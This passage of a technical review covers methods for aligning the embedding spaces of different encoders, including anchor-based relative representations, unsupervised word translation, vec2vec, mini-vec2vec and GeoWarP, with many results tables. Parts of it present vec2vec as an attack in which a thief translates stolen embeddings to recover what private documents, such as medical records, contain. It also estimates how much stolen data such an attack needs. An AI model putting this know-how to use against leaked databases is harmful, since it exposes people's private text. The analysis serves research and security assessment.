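| ViT-S → RexNet | 90.3 | 71.1 | 88.1 |
| French → German | 93.8 | 67.4 | 92.2 |
| Chinese → English | 88.4 | 81.2 | 86.9 |

The difference was larger for small language models (two sizes of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B). Svendsen and colleagues looked for each sentence's match among another model's relative vectors. The correct match ranked first in 0.3% to 10% of cases with random anchors and cosine similarity, and in 82% to 96% with the new method. The sentences came from templates, so natural text might give different numbers.

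Both changes are needed, because learned anchors did no better than random ones with cosine similarity, and whitening with random anchors was often worse than plain cosine similarity. The results for RexNet suggest that too few anchors wasn't the only reason it did poorly in the original study, since 300 well-placed anchors were enough.

Two things qualify these results. First, the learned anchors use far more paired data than the baseline. Each is a mixture from a large pool, and accuracy levelled off only at about 5,000 to 10,000 paired images, while the baseline had 300. With thousands of pairs, one could fit an affine or orthogonal map directly, but Svendsen and colleagues don't compare their method with that. Second, near-perfect classification doesn't mean that individual images match, because a classifier needs only the right class. The experiments with colour patches and noise showed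 that this can require very little. Between two vision transformers, the average reciprocal rank was only 0.40 with the learned anchors, though the baseline reached just 0.02.

*ReLATE* (Kim, Hong and Park, 2026) goes further for images and text by using free vectors as anchors instead of inputs or mixtures of inputs. It trains 512 anchors in each encoder's space on 82,783 captioned photographs, so that matching images and captions get similar relative vectors. It also compares each image patch and word with the anchors separately, and gives most weight to the patches and words closest to each anchor. The next table gives averages over several datasets for classification and for ranking the right caption or image first.

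| Anchors | Classification (%) | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 fixed pairs, as in ASIF | 29.0 | 3.9 |
| All 82,783 pairs, fixed | 43.9 | 17.1 |
| 512 learned vectors, patches and words weighted equally | 50.0 | 48.3 |
| 512 learned vectors, weighted by anchor | 51.2 | 59.2 |

Learning the anchors accounts for most of the improvement in retrieval. But it loses much of the original method's appeal, because Kim and colleagues train about a million parameters and a new encoder would need its own anchors. This is close to a trained stitch that maps both models into a shared space.

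### How many pairs, and where the method breaks

Anchors are paired data, but they don't need labels and don't have to resemble the task's data. For the language test, Moschella and colleagues replaced the translated reviews they had used as anchors with 768 parallel sentences from Wikipedia. The score fell from 82.8 to 78.5 for Spanish and from 78.5 to 70.4 for French, and barely changed for Japanese.

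| Study | What it connects | Paired data |
|---|---|---|
| Moschella and colleagues | two sets of English word embeddings | 300 words |
| Maiorca and colleagues | two runs of an image autoencoder | 1,000 images |
| Maiorca and colleagues | text encoders and image encoders | 2,000 illustrated articles |
| Svendsen and colleagues | image encoders of different architectures | 5,000–10,000 images for near-peak accuracy |
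| Norelli and colleagues | image and text encoders | 10,000 pairs for 18% on ImageNet, 1.6 million for 61% |

The width of the space is a rough guide to how many anchors are needed. Cosines with $k$ anchors capture only the part of a vector that lies in the anchors' span. With 300 anchors in a 768-dimensional space, they miss at least 468 directions, which does no harm if the task doesn't depend on them. Likewise, a Procrustes fit with far fewer pairs than dimensions leaves the rotation undetermined in the directions the pairs don't span. The choice of anchors seems to matter less than their number. In the word-embedding test, anchors spread as far apart as possible did best on two of three measures, but random ones came close.

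More anchors don't repair every failure. If one space is a nonlinear distortion of the other, no rotation or affine map will align them, and Svendsen and colleagues say that their method has no guarantee in that case either. Pairs can also be uninformative. Norelli and colleagues note that if the captions in ASIF's list were file names from a camera, ASIF could not recognise anything, even with perfect encoders. All of these methods need at least some pairs, whereas vec2vec, the translator of Jha and colleagues, needs none.

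## How does vec2vec translate embeddings without any matched examples?

When two models have no known inputs in common, the main clue to how their latent spaces correspond is the shape of the data in each. vec2vec (Jha et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses this clue to learn to convert embeddings between two encoders in both directions. It trains on a large set of embeddings from each encoder, computed from different texts.

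### Shapes that fit together in only one way

Suppose one model encodes three texts as the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line. A second model encodes the same texts as 7, 9 and 10, but nobody knows which point belongs to which text. We can match the points by comparing their distances to the others in their set. In the first set, the point at 0 is 1 and 3 away from the others, the point at 1 is 1 and 2 away, and the point at 3 is 2 and 3 away. The points with these distances in the second set are 10, 9 and 7, respectively. So 0 must correspond to 10, 1 to 9 and 3 to 7, and the map is $x \mapsto 10 - x$. This map also works for texts the second model has never encoded. A new text at 2 in the first space belongs at 8 in the second.

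By contrast, if the points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, like the three words 120 degrees apart, all six matchings preserve the distances. Points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have two such matchings, one that keeps their order and one that reverses it.

If any matching preserves the distances, the number of matchings that do equals the number of symmetries of the cloud. A symmetry is a way of moving the cloud exactly onto itself, including leaving every point in place. Applying a symmetry before a distance-preserving matching gives another distance-preserving matching, and any two such matchings differ by a symmetry. *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (2020) proves a similar result, under certain assumptions, for CycleGAN, a method for translating between two unpaired sets of images. It also shows that a CycleGAN trained to translate a set of data into itself can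 learn a symmetry other than leaving the data unchanged.

*When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) describes the ideal case for words, in which the embedding spaces of two languages have exactly the same shape. The tables of cosine similarities between all pairs of words in each language are then identical except for the order of their rows and columns. The spaces of real models never match exactly, so one has to look for the matching that makes the tables differ least. A near-symmetry can then do as much harm as an exact one. For example, if a triangle has sides of 3, 3.1 and 3.2 but the length of each side differs by 0.2 between the two models, a wrong matching may fit better than the right one.

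The argument also applies when the models have encoded different texts. No embedding from one model then has a match from the other, but two large samples of similar texts should still form point clouds of nearly the same shape.

### Word translation without a dictionary

vec2vec builds on earlier work that translated single words between languages. Word embeddings trained separately on English and Spanish text have similar shapes because people use words for similar things in similar contexts. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues fitted a linear map between two such spaces using a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did without the dictionary.

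They trained a *discriminator*, a small classifier that estimates whether a vector is a mapped sender vector or a genuine receiver vector. With $W$ as the map, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ as the sender's word vectors and $y_1,\dots,y_m$ as the receiver's, the discriminator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log P(\text{sender}\mid Wx_i)\;-\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \log P(\text{receiver}\mid y_j).$$

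They alternated between training the discriminator and training $W$ on the same loss with the two labels exchanged, so the map improves when the discriminator's predictions get worse. If a good discriminator can do no better than guess, the mapped English cloud must lie almost exactly on top of the Spanish one. This is *adversarial training*, the method used in generative adversarial networks (GANs).

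To keep $W$ close to an orthogonal map, Conneau and colleagues applied the update $W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta WW^\top W$ after each training step, with $\beta = 0.01$. If $W$ stretches a direction by a factor $s$, the update changes that factor to $(1+\beta)s-\beta s^3$, which moves it towards 1 from either side.

The resulting map was fairly accurate for common words. They then kept only the pairs of most frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours, and used these pairs as a dictionary to compute a Procrustes fit.

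One remaining problem was *hubs*, vectors that are the nearest neighbour of a great many others and so often come up as wrong translations. The corrected similarity score is

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx,y)=2\cos(Wx,y)-r_T(Wx)-r_S(y),$$

where $r_T(Wx)$ is the mean cosine between the mapped word and its ten nearest neighbours in the receiver's space, and $r_S(y)$ is the mean cosine between $y$ and its ten nearest mapped words. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.70 with the mapped word and an average of 0.68 with its own neighbours, while the right translation has 0.65 and 0.50. Plain cosine picks the hub. Leaving out $r_T$, which is the same for both, the corrected score is 1.40 − 0.68 = 0.72 for the hub and 1.30 − 0.50 = 0.80 for the right translation.

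Without a dictionary, one also can't measure accuracy to decide which training run to keep. Conneau and colleagues instead translated the 10,000 most frequent words and averaged the cosine similarity between each word and its supposed translation. This average correlated closely with accuracy.

The method found a correct Spanish translation for 81.7% of 1,500 English words, choosing from 200,000 candidates. A Procrustes fit on a 5,000-word dictionary scored 81.4%. The dictionary helped for more distant languages, where the Procrustes fit scored 51.7% against the method's 44.0% for Russian, and 42.7% against 32.5% for Chinese.

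Other papers changed the method. *Two Way Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (2019) trains a second map in the opposite direction at the same time, which generally improved the translations. *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) uses VecMap, a program that needs no discriminator. VecMap first computes how similar each word is to the other words in its own language, then pairs words across the two languages when these similarities have similar distributions. The points 0, 1 and 3 could be matched to a shifted copy of themselves in much the same way, because each has a different set of distances to the other two. VecMap uses these pairs to start the map, then refines it repeatedly.

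### When word translation failed

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested the method of Conneau and colleagues on more languages. For comparison, they skipped the adversarial step and started the Procrustes fit from words spelled the same in both languages. The table gives the percentage of words translated correctly.

| Language pair | Adversarial start | Identically spelled words |
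|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 |

Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words didn't help, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the failures. Chance played a part, because with other random seeds about one run in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek matched the result for Turkish.

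Translation failed under some conditions even between English and Spanish. Accuracy was close to zero when the two sets of embeddings came from different kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and medical documents. It also fell from 81.9% to 0.0% when the English embeddings came from the skip-gram algorithm, which predicts a word's neighbours, and the Spanish ones came from CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours. The Spanish CBOW embeddings were about as good as the skip-gram ones on their own, so the problem seems to have been a difference in shape between the English and Spanish embeddings.

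Søgaard and colleagues also compared the shapes directly by taking ten samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations and linking each word to its nearest neighbours in its own language. The pattern of links was the same in both languages for only one of the ten samples. Across the eight language pairs they tested, a measure of the patterns' similarity had a correlation of about 0.89 with translation accuracy.

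These failures make vec2vec's success surprising, since it connects encoders that differ in architecture, training data and training method. Its task is easier in other respects, because both encoders process text in the same language and, in the experiments, their texts came from the same collection.

### What the translator is given

Jha and colleagues imagine a thief who has stolen a database of embeddings $u_i = M_1(d_i)$ but has neither the documents $d_i$ nor the sender $M_1$. The thief knows only that the documents are text and what language they are in. He can run a receiver $M_2$ on any text, and he wants a translator $F$ that maps each $u_i$ close to $M_2(d_i)$. He could then use tools that work on the receiver's embeddings to learn what the documents contain.

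### Adapters around a shared network

The translator has five parts. The input adapters $A_1$ and $A_2$ convert embeddings from the two encoders into vectors of a common width. A shared network $T$ processes these vectors, and its output is the shared latent space. The output adapters $B_1$ and $B_2$ convert the latent vectors back into embeddings for one encoder or the other. Combining the parts gives four routes:

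$$F_1 = B_2\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad F_2 = B_1\circ T\circ A_2,$$

$$R_1 = B_1\circ T\circ A_1,\qquad R_2 = B_2\circ T\circ A_2.$$

$F_1$ translates from the first encoder's space to the second's, and $F_2$ translates back. $R_1$ and $R_2$ map an embedding through the shared latent space and back to its own space. Jha and colleagues call $T$ the "backbone", but it is unrelated to the language models underlying the encoders, which are also called backbones.

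All five parts are multilayer perceptrons, rather than the convolutional networks usually used for image translation, because neighbouring entries of an embedding aren't related the way neighbouring pixels are.

Sharing $T$ and the output adapters makes translation possible. On the route $R_2$, the correct output is the input itself, so $B_2$ can learn to turn latent vectors from the second encoder into proper embeddings for that encoder. If the first encoder's texts end up in the same places in the latent space as similar texts from the second, $B_2$ will decode them correctly too, even though it was trained without matched pairs. The remaining losses are meant to align the two sets of latent vectors.

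### The losses

vec2vec's adversarial losses use four discriminators. Two, one in each encoder's output space, learn to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones. The other two work on the latent vectors, and training against them pushes the two encoders' latent distributions to match. As in word translation, the translator is trained to make the discriminators fail.

**Reconstruction.** An embedding that passes through the latent space and back to its own space should come out unchanged. With $x$ standing for embeddings from the first encoder, $y$ for embeddings from the second and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them,

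$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|R_1(x)-x\|^2+\mathbb{E}_y\|R_2(y)-y\|^2.$$

**Cycle consistency.** An embedding translated into the other space and back should also return to where it started:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}} = \mathbb{E}_x\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2+\mathbb{E}_y\|F_1(F_2(y))-y\|^2.$$

This prevents the translator from discarding information, since two texts with the same translation could not both return to their starting points.

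**Vector space preservation.** Two texts should be about as similar after translation as before. For a batch of $B$ embeddings from each encoder,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VSP}}=\frac1{B^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\big(x_i\cdot x_j-F_1(x_i)\cdot F_1(x_j)\big)^2+\big(y_i\cdot y_j-F_2(y_i)\cdot F_2(y_j)\big)^2\Big].$$

For vectors of length 1, keeping the dot products means keeping the distances. (The paper prints the two translated terms the other way round. Since the $x$ and $y$ come from different texts, that would compare the similarity of two texts with that of two unrelated ones, so the version above is probably what Jha and colleagues meant.)

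The last loss matters because the others can miss wrong translations. Suppose both encoders place the same three texts at 0, 1 and 3, but the translator sends 0 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 0, and the reverse translator undoes this. Every translation is wrong, but the discriminators can't detect the error because the translated points are still 0, 1 and 3. The cycle loss is zero because every point returns to its place after a round trip, and the reconstruction loss can be zero too. The error shows up only in the distances between points, since the first two were 1 apart before translation and are 2 apart afterwards. Conneau and colleagues avoided such shuffles by keeping their map close to a rotation, but vec2vec's networks are nonlinear and can rearrange points much more freely.

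Training combines everything into one objective:

$$\min_\theta\max_{D}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_{\text{gen}}\big(\lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_{\text{CC}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CC}}+\lambda_{\text{VSP}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{VSP}}\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the five parts, $D$ for the four discriminators and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the sum of the adversarial losses. The $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts and need tuning.

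### Results on familiar text

The main experiments used five encoders, each of which produces embeddings of 768 numbers. GTE, E5 and Stella are based on BERT. GTR is based on another language model, T5, and Granite is based on RoBERTa, which has nearly the same architecture as BERT but was trained separately. For each pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues trained one translator that works in both directions. They embedded a million short passages with each encoder, using different passages for the two. The passages came from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Because training is unstable, they started from several initialisations and kept the best.

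They tested the translators on 65,536 other passages from the same dataset, in pools of 8,192. The table shows some of the results. "Untranslated" means comparing the sender's raw embeddings with the receiver's.

| Sender → receiver | Cosine, untranslated | Cosine, translated | Top-1, untranslated | Top-1, translated | Mean rank, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same backbone* | | | | | |
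| Stella → GTE | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E5 → Stella | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTE → E5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5.19 |
| *Different backbones* | | | | | |
| Stella → GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| GTR → Granite | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| GTE → GTR | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 2.64 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 2.88 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 2.56 |

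The high accuracy between the BERT-based encoders is weak evidence of vec2vec's ability, since their raw embeddings already matched. Translation brings the vectors much closer to their targets, which matters for tools built for genuine receiver embeddings. But it can also introduce errors. From GTE to E5, it worsens the mean rank from 1.00 to 5.19. Since 99% of the texts still rank first, the few misses must rank hundreds of places down on average.

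The important results are for the fourteen directions between encoders with different backbones, where vec2vec's top-1 accuracy ranges from 0.82 to 1.00 and the correct text's average rank is between 1.02 and 2.88 out of 8,192. The raw embeddings have an accuracy of 0.00, as does the baseline that uses optimal transport, a matching method, with a known list of candidates. Chance could not produce vec2vec's results, so the sets of embeddings from these encoders must be similar enough in shape to determine almost completely which embeddings correspond.

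The paper's introduction claims cosine similarities as high as 0.96, but the highest value in the results is 0.92, for translation from Stella to GTE. The highest between models with different backbones is 0.87.

### Tweets and medical records

Jha and colleagues then applied the same translators to 800 tweets and to 8,192 hospital patient records from the MIMIC dataset. The table shows how often the correct text ranked first.

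| Sender → receiver | Natural Questions | Tweets | Medical records | Medical records, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same backbone* | | | | |
| Stella → GTE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E5 → GTE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| E5 → Stella | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| *Different backbones* | | | | |
| Granite → GTR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Stella → GTR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
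| Granite → GTE | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GTR → E5 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the translators worked well on tweets, though ranking the correct match first is easier among 800 candidates than among 8,192. On medical records, accuracy between different backbones fell to 0.01–0.60, and it was below 0.30 in eleven of the fourteen directions. The translations still carried information. From Granite to GTE, for example, the correct record ranked about 346th on average, within the top 5% of the pool.

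The average cosine similarity barely changed. For translations from Granite to GTE, it fell from 0.87 to 0.85, while top-1 accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.08. Patient records resemble one another much more than random Wikipedia passages do, so a small error can rank many wrong records above the right one.

The similarity of the records can't be the whole explanation. E5's raw embeddings matched the right record in GTE's space 98% of the time, but only 60% after translation. So both encoders' embeddings distinguished the records well enough, and the translator blurred the differences. Jha and colleagues suggest that vec2vec learns translations that don't depend on a text's subject. The medical results support a weaker claim, that the broad arrangement of the embeddings carries over to unfamiliar subjects but much of the fine detail doesn't.

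These tests also differ from the theft that Jha and colleagues describe. The translators had learned from a million of the sender's embeddings of general text. A thief who had only a hospital's stolen database and couldn't run the sender would have to train on embeddings of medical records and find suitable texts for the receiver. In every experiment, both encoders' training texts came from Natural Questions. Word translation failed when the two sides used different kinds of text, and these experiments don't show whether vec2vec would too.

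### CLIP and a larger encoder

The results were weaker with CLIP's text encoder. All the texts again came from Natural Questions.

| Other encoder | Top-1 into CLIP | Top-1 from CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Stella | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GTR | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| E5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Translation between CLIP and either GTE or E5 essentially failed. Translation between CLIP and either Granite or Stella partly worked, and worked better from CLIP than into it. CLIP's difficulties could come from its embeddings having 512 numbers instead of 768, or from its training on images, which may have arranged texts by how they would look in a picture. Jha and colleagues don't separate these explanations. The failures with GTE and E5 may also come from training runs that went wrong, since both encoders build on BERT, as does Stella, for which translation partly worked.

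A difference in model size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Jha and colleagues translated between GTE and an encoder from the Qwen family that has 4 billion parameters, 37 times as many as GTE, and whose embeddings have 2,560 dimensions. Top-1 accuracy was 0.92 from GTE to Qwen and 0.88 from Qwen to GTE, though testing on pools of only 1,024 texts somewhat inflates these scores. Training took 20 days on a single high-end processor.

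### How many embeddings are enough?

To find out how much stolen data an attacker would need, Jha and colleagues reduced the number of GTE embeddings and kept the number of GTR embeddings at a million. They then translated from GTE into GTR.

| GTE embeddings | Top-1 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |

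This setup imitates the theft fairly well, because an attacker can produce any number of receiver embeddings but has only the stolen vectors from the sender. With 50,000 stolen vectors, he would do nearly as well as with a million. With 10,000, the translator did better than chance but almost never ranked the right text first. The experiment covered only one pair of encoders and no sample sizes between 10,000 and 50,000, so the number of vectors at which translation starts to work is uncertain.

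### What happens when a loss is removed

Jha and colleagues also trained GTE-to-GTR translators with parts of the method missing. A random ordering would give a mean rank of about 4,096.

| Version | Cosine | Top-1 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vec2vec | 0.75 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| No vector space preservation | 0.58 | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| No cycle consistency | 0.50 | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| No latent discriminators | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3,897 |
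| Neither vector space preservation nor cycle consistency | 0.47 | 0.00 | 3,365 |
| No tuning of the loss weights and other settings | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4,012 |

Every incomplete version failed, and Jha and colleagues conclude that each component appears to be critical. The failure without vector space preservation is unsurprising given the shuffled points. However, they never removed the reconstruction loss or the output discriminators, so the table doesn't show whether these are necessary. The last row also shows that even the full set of losses did no better than chance when the settings were wrong.

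Chance is another possible explanation for the failures. In a separate test, Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators with different starting weights for two encoders with the same backbone, and 15 for two with different backbones. With the same backbone, 14 of the 15 reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 0.80 within ten passes through the data, and the other reached 0.72. With different backbones, only 3 of the 15 reached 0.80. (The paper prints the same pair, E5 into GTE, for both groups, so it is unclear which unrelated encoders they used.)

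If complete translators for GTE and GTR also succeed in only about one run in five, a single failed run is weak evidence that the missing loss was needed. With one run each, all five incomplete versions would fail about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) even if none of the changes mattered. Jha and colleagues don't state how many initialisations they tried for each version. There are good reasons to think the losses help, but the table alone doesn't prove that each one is necessary.

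The instability is also a problem for an attacker. At a success rate of one in five, ten runs would produce at least one good translator about 89% of the time, but the attacker would still have to recognise it without any matched texts to test it on. Conneau and colleagues had a substitute score for this. Jha and colleagues don't state how they chose their best runs, so it is unclear whether someone without matched pairs could have made the same choice. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) also describes vec2vec as computationally demanding and unstable, and proposes a linear replacement.

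## How reliable is translation without matched examples, and does it reach from images to text?

vec2vec can translate accurately between text encoders with different backbones, but most of its training runs for such encoders failed. Dar blames adversarial training, which can oscillate or fail to converge. Several other methods do without discriminators. They search directly for the matching between two clouds of vectors, or for the rotation that lays one cloud over the other.

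### Two ways to score a matching

*Gromov-Wasserstein matching* compares only the distances or similarities inside each space, so the two spaces can have different coordinates and even different widths. Let $C_{ik}$ be the similarity of the sender's vectors $i$ and $k$, and $C'_{jl}$ that of the receiver's vectors $j$ and $l$. The matching is a table $T$ of non-negative weights, in which a large $T_{ij}$ pairs $i$ with $j$, and all the vectors in a space have the same total weight. The best table solves

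$$\min_T\;\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(C_{ik}-C'_{jl}\big)^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{kl}.$$

A matching has a large error if it pairs $i$ with $j$ and $k$ with $l$ although the similarity between $i$ and $k$ is very different from that between $j$ and $l$. Suppose one space contains the points 0, 1 and 3 and the other contains 10, 9 and 7. The right matching (0 with 10, 1 with 9 and 3 with 7) has zero error because all three distances agree. Matching the points in ascending order (0 with 7, 1 with 9 and 3 with 10) has a positive error because it pairs a distance of 1 with a distance of 2, and a distance of 2 with a distance of 1.

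The search is hard because the penalty for each pairing depends on all the others. If every vector must have exactly one partner, this is a *quadratic assignment problem*, and no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, looked for a good solution without a guarantee that it was the best one. Their algorithm starts from a guess at $T$, calculates the penalty for each pairing as if the rest of the guess were right, solves the much easier matching problem with those penalties, and repeats. They used the resulting table directly as a dictionary with probabilities. For large vocabularies, they matched only some of the words and mapped the rest with a Procrustes fit.

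*Wasserstein Procrustes* looks for the matching and an orthogonal map $W$ at the same time:

$$\min_{W,\,T}\;\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,\|Wx_i-y_j\|^2 .$$

Here $x_i$ are the sender's vectors and $y_j$ the receiver's. The procedure alternates between finding the one-to-one assignment $T$ that minimizes the objective with $W$ fixed and computing a Procrustes fit for $W$ with $T$ fixed. Neither step can increase the objective, and the procedure eventually converges.

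Alternating between assignment and Procrustes fitting may settle on the wrong answer. Subtracting each set's mean from the same three points and their partners, then multiplying by three to avoid fractions, gives −4, −1 and 5 in the first space, with partners 4, 1 and −5 in the second. On a line there are only two orthogonal maps, $W=1$, which leaves the points in place, and $W=-1$, which reflects them. The right answer is $W=-1$, which brings the total squared distance between partners to zero. If we start from $W=1$, the assignment with the smallest total squared distance pairs −4 with −5, −1 with 1 and 5 with 4, for a total of $1+4+1=6$. The products of these pairs add up to $20-1+20=39$, which is positive, so the Procrustes fit returns $W=1$ again and the procedure is stuck. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, there are infinitely many rotations to start from and many more ways to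 get stuck.

A neutral starting point doesn't help either. If $T$ spreads its weight evenly over all possible pairings, the Procrustes fit depends only on the means of the two sets, which are both zero once the data are centred, so the fit has no signal. Researchers in word translation therefore put a lot of effort into finding a good starting point. VecMap, for example, finds one by comparing the words' sorted lists of similarities. But as Dar points out, methods of this kind rely on two vocabularies that largely overlap. Two samples of different passages don't meet this condition, because they have no passage in common.

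### Cluster centres as landmarks

Dar's mini-vec2vec matches groups of texts before matching individual ones. Two large samples of encyclopedia passages may share no passage, but both probably contain a group about sport and a group about medicine.

1. Centre both sets of embeddings and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Divide each set into 20 clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that assigns every vector to the nearest of 20 centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats.
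3. Pair the 20 centres in one space with the 20 in the other so that the two tables of cosine similarities agree as well as possible. This is again quadratic assignment, but with so few items a simple search finds a good answer within seconds.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thirty times and use all 600 matched centres as anchors, which gives every passage a relative representation with 600 entries.
5. Pair each sender vector with the average of the 50 receiver vectors whose relative representations are closest to its own, and compute a Procrustes fit.

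A single matching of cluster centres is often wrong, so Dar combines thirty. Schnaus and colleagues later tested their own version of this initial step. Increasing the rounds of clustering from one to thirty reduced the mean FOSCTTM between two text encoders from 0.103 to 0.0003.

Dar then refines the map in a loop. Each round translates 10,000 sender vectors, pairs each with the average of its 50 nearest receiver vectors, computes a new Procrustes fit, and averages it with the old map. The last step does the same once, using the centres of 500 clusters. Averaging over neighbours is necessary because no passage has an exact partner in the other set.

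The test used the same five encoders as vec2vec, with about 26,000 passages per encoder, whereas vec2vec had used a million. Averaged over three runs, top-1 accuracy was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 20 directions. Accuracy improved most where vec2vec had been weakest, such as from E5 to GTR, where it rose from 0.82 to 0.96. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor, according to Dar. The result is also better evidence of shared geometry than vec2vec's, because the final map is linear and close to a rotation.

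GTR and GTE were the one difficult pair of models. Runs with 20 clusters often ended in a worse solution, so Dar used 30 for that pair, which made failures from GTR to GTE rarer but did not eliminate them. The damage was small, because the failed runs still ranked the right passage first about 90% of the time. But Dar had matched examples and could see that runs had failed, whereas a user without them might have kept using 20 clusters.

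GeoWarP, the method of Schnaus and colleagues, uses the same kind of start and then runs Wasserstein Procrustes. It clusters each space into 30 centres and pairs them in the order that gives the highest linear CKA, which is nearly the same as Gromov-Wasserstein matching restricted to the centres. If the rows of $A_s$ and $B_s$ hold the centres from repetition $s$ and $P_s$ is the permutation that pairs them, GeoWarP computes

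$$M=\frac{1}{SC}\sum_{s=1}^{S}A_s^\top P_s B_s$$

with $S=30$ repetitions and $C=30$ centres. The number $x^\top My$ is high when $x$ and $y$ lie close to the same matched centres. GeoWarP uses it to assign partners one to one, computes a first rotation, and then alternates between assignment and Procrustes fit 100 times on random batches of 10,000.

Schnaus and colleagues compared this starting point with others, without any refinement. The table gives the mean FOSCTTM for a pair of text encoders (GTR and GTE) and for an image encoder paired with a language model, applied to photographs and captions.

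| Start | Text to text | Images to captions |
|---|---|---|
| VecMap's sorted lists | 0.499 | 0.472 |
| Matching the main directions of variation | 0.503 | 0.265 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, random start | 0.455 | 0.432 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, even start | 0.527 | 0.316 |
| Cluster centres, mini-vec2vec's search | 0.070 | 0.092 |
| Cluster centres, GeoWarP's search | 0.000 | 0.076 |

For text, every start that matches individual vectors scores close to 0.5, which is chance. The methods in the last two rows both use 30 centres per space, but one searches more thoroughly for the best pairing. Schnaus and colleagues conclude that the quality of this search matters more than any other part of the algorithm.

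### Rotating one cloud onto the other

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, skip the matching altogether. Their method, HGA, scales all vectors to length 1, which turns each space into points on a sphere. It then rotates one sphere until its crowded regions lie on the crowded regions of the other. If $\theta_{ij}(R)$ is the angle between the sender's vector $i$, rotated by $R$, and the receiver's vector $j$, HGA maximises

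$$J(R)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\theta_{ij}(R)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of vectors. A pair adds almost 1 to the sum if its angle is small compared with $\sigma$ and almost nothing if it is large. The search climbs from a random rotation, so it can also get stuck. Narayanaswamy and colleagues restart it 50 times and keep the rotation with the highest $J$.

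They used these rotations as stitches between image classifiers with the same design. The stitched networks scored 96.6% on MNIST, 72.8% on CIFAR-10 and 31.2% on CIFAR-100. These scores were at most 3.3 points lower than those of a Procrustes fit that used all 1,024 pairs, which scored 96.8%, 73.5% and 34.5%. An earlier unpaired method based on latent functional maps scored 27.7%, 19.6% and 1.4%.

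These conditions were easier than vec2vec's. The two networks had the same architecture, and both had probably encoded the same 1,024 images, since the supervised comparison used all of them as pairs. On more complex spaces, such as CLIP's embeddings or English and French word embeddings, HGA often still needed anchors.

### Why the average run matters

Schnaus and colleagues also compared vec2vec, mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP on Natural Questions. They took all ten pairings of vec2vec's five encoders, gave each encoder 250,000 passages, and averaged over random seeds. The mean FOSCTTM (fraction of samples closer than the true match) was 0.4094 for vec2vec, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.0000 for GeoWarP. In a test pool of 8,192 passages, an average of about 3,350 wrong passages ranked ahead of the right one with vec2vec, two or three with mini-vec2vec, and fewer than one with GeoWarP.

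The vec2vec figure seems to contradict the accuracies of 0.82 to 1.00 that Jha and colleagues reported for the same encoders. They trained each translator from several initialisations and kept the best, which probably explains much of the gap. If every run either succeeded completely or ended at chance, an average of 0.41 would mean that about 18% of runs succeeded. The comparison may also somewhat understate vec2vec's performance, since it had only a quarter as many passages per encoder as in the original experiments.

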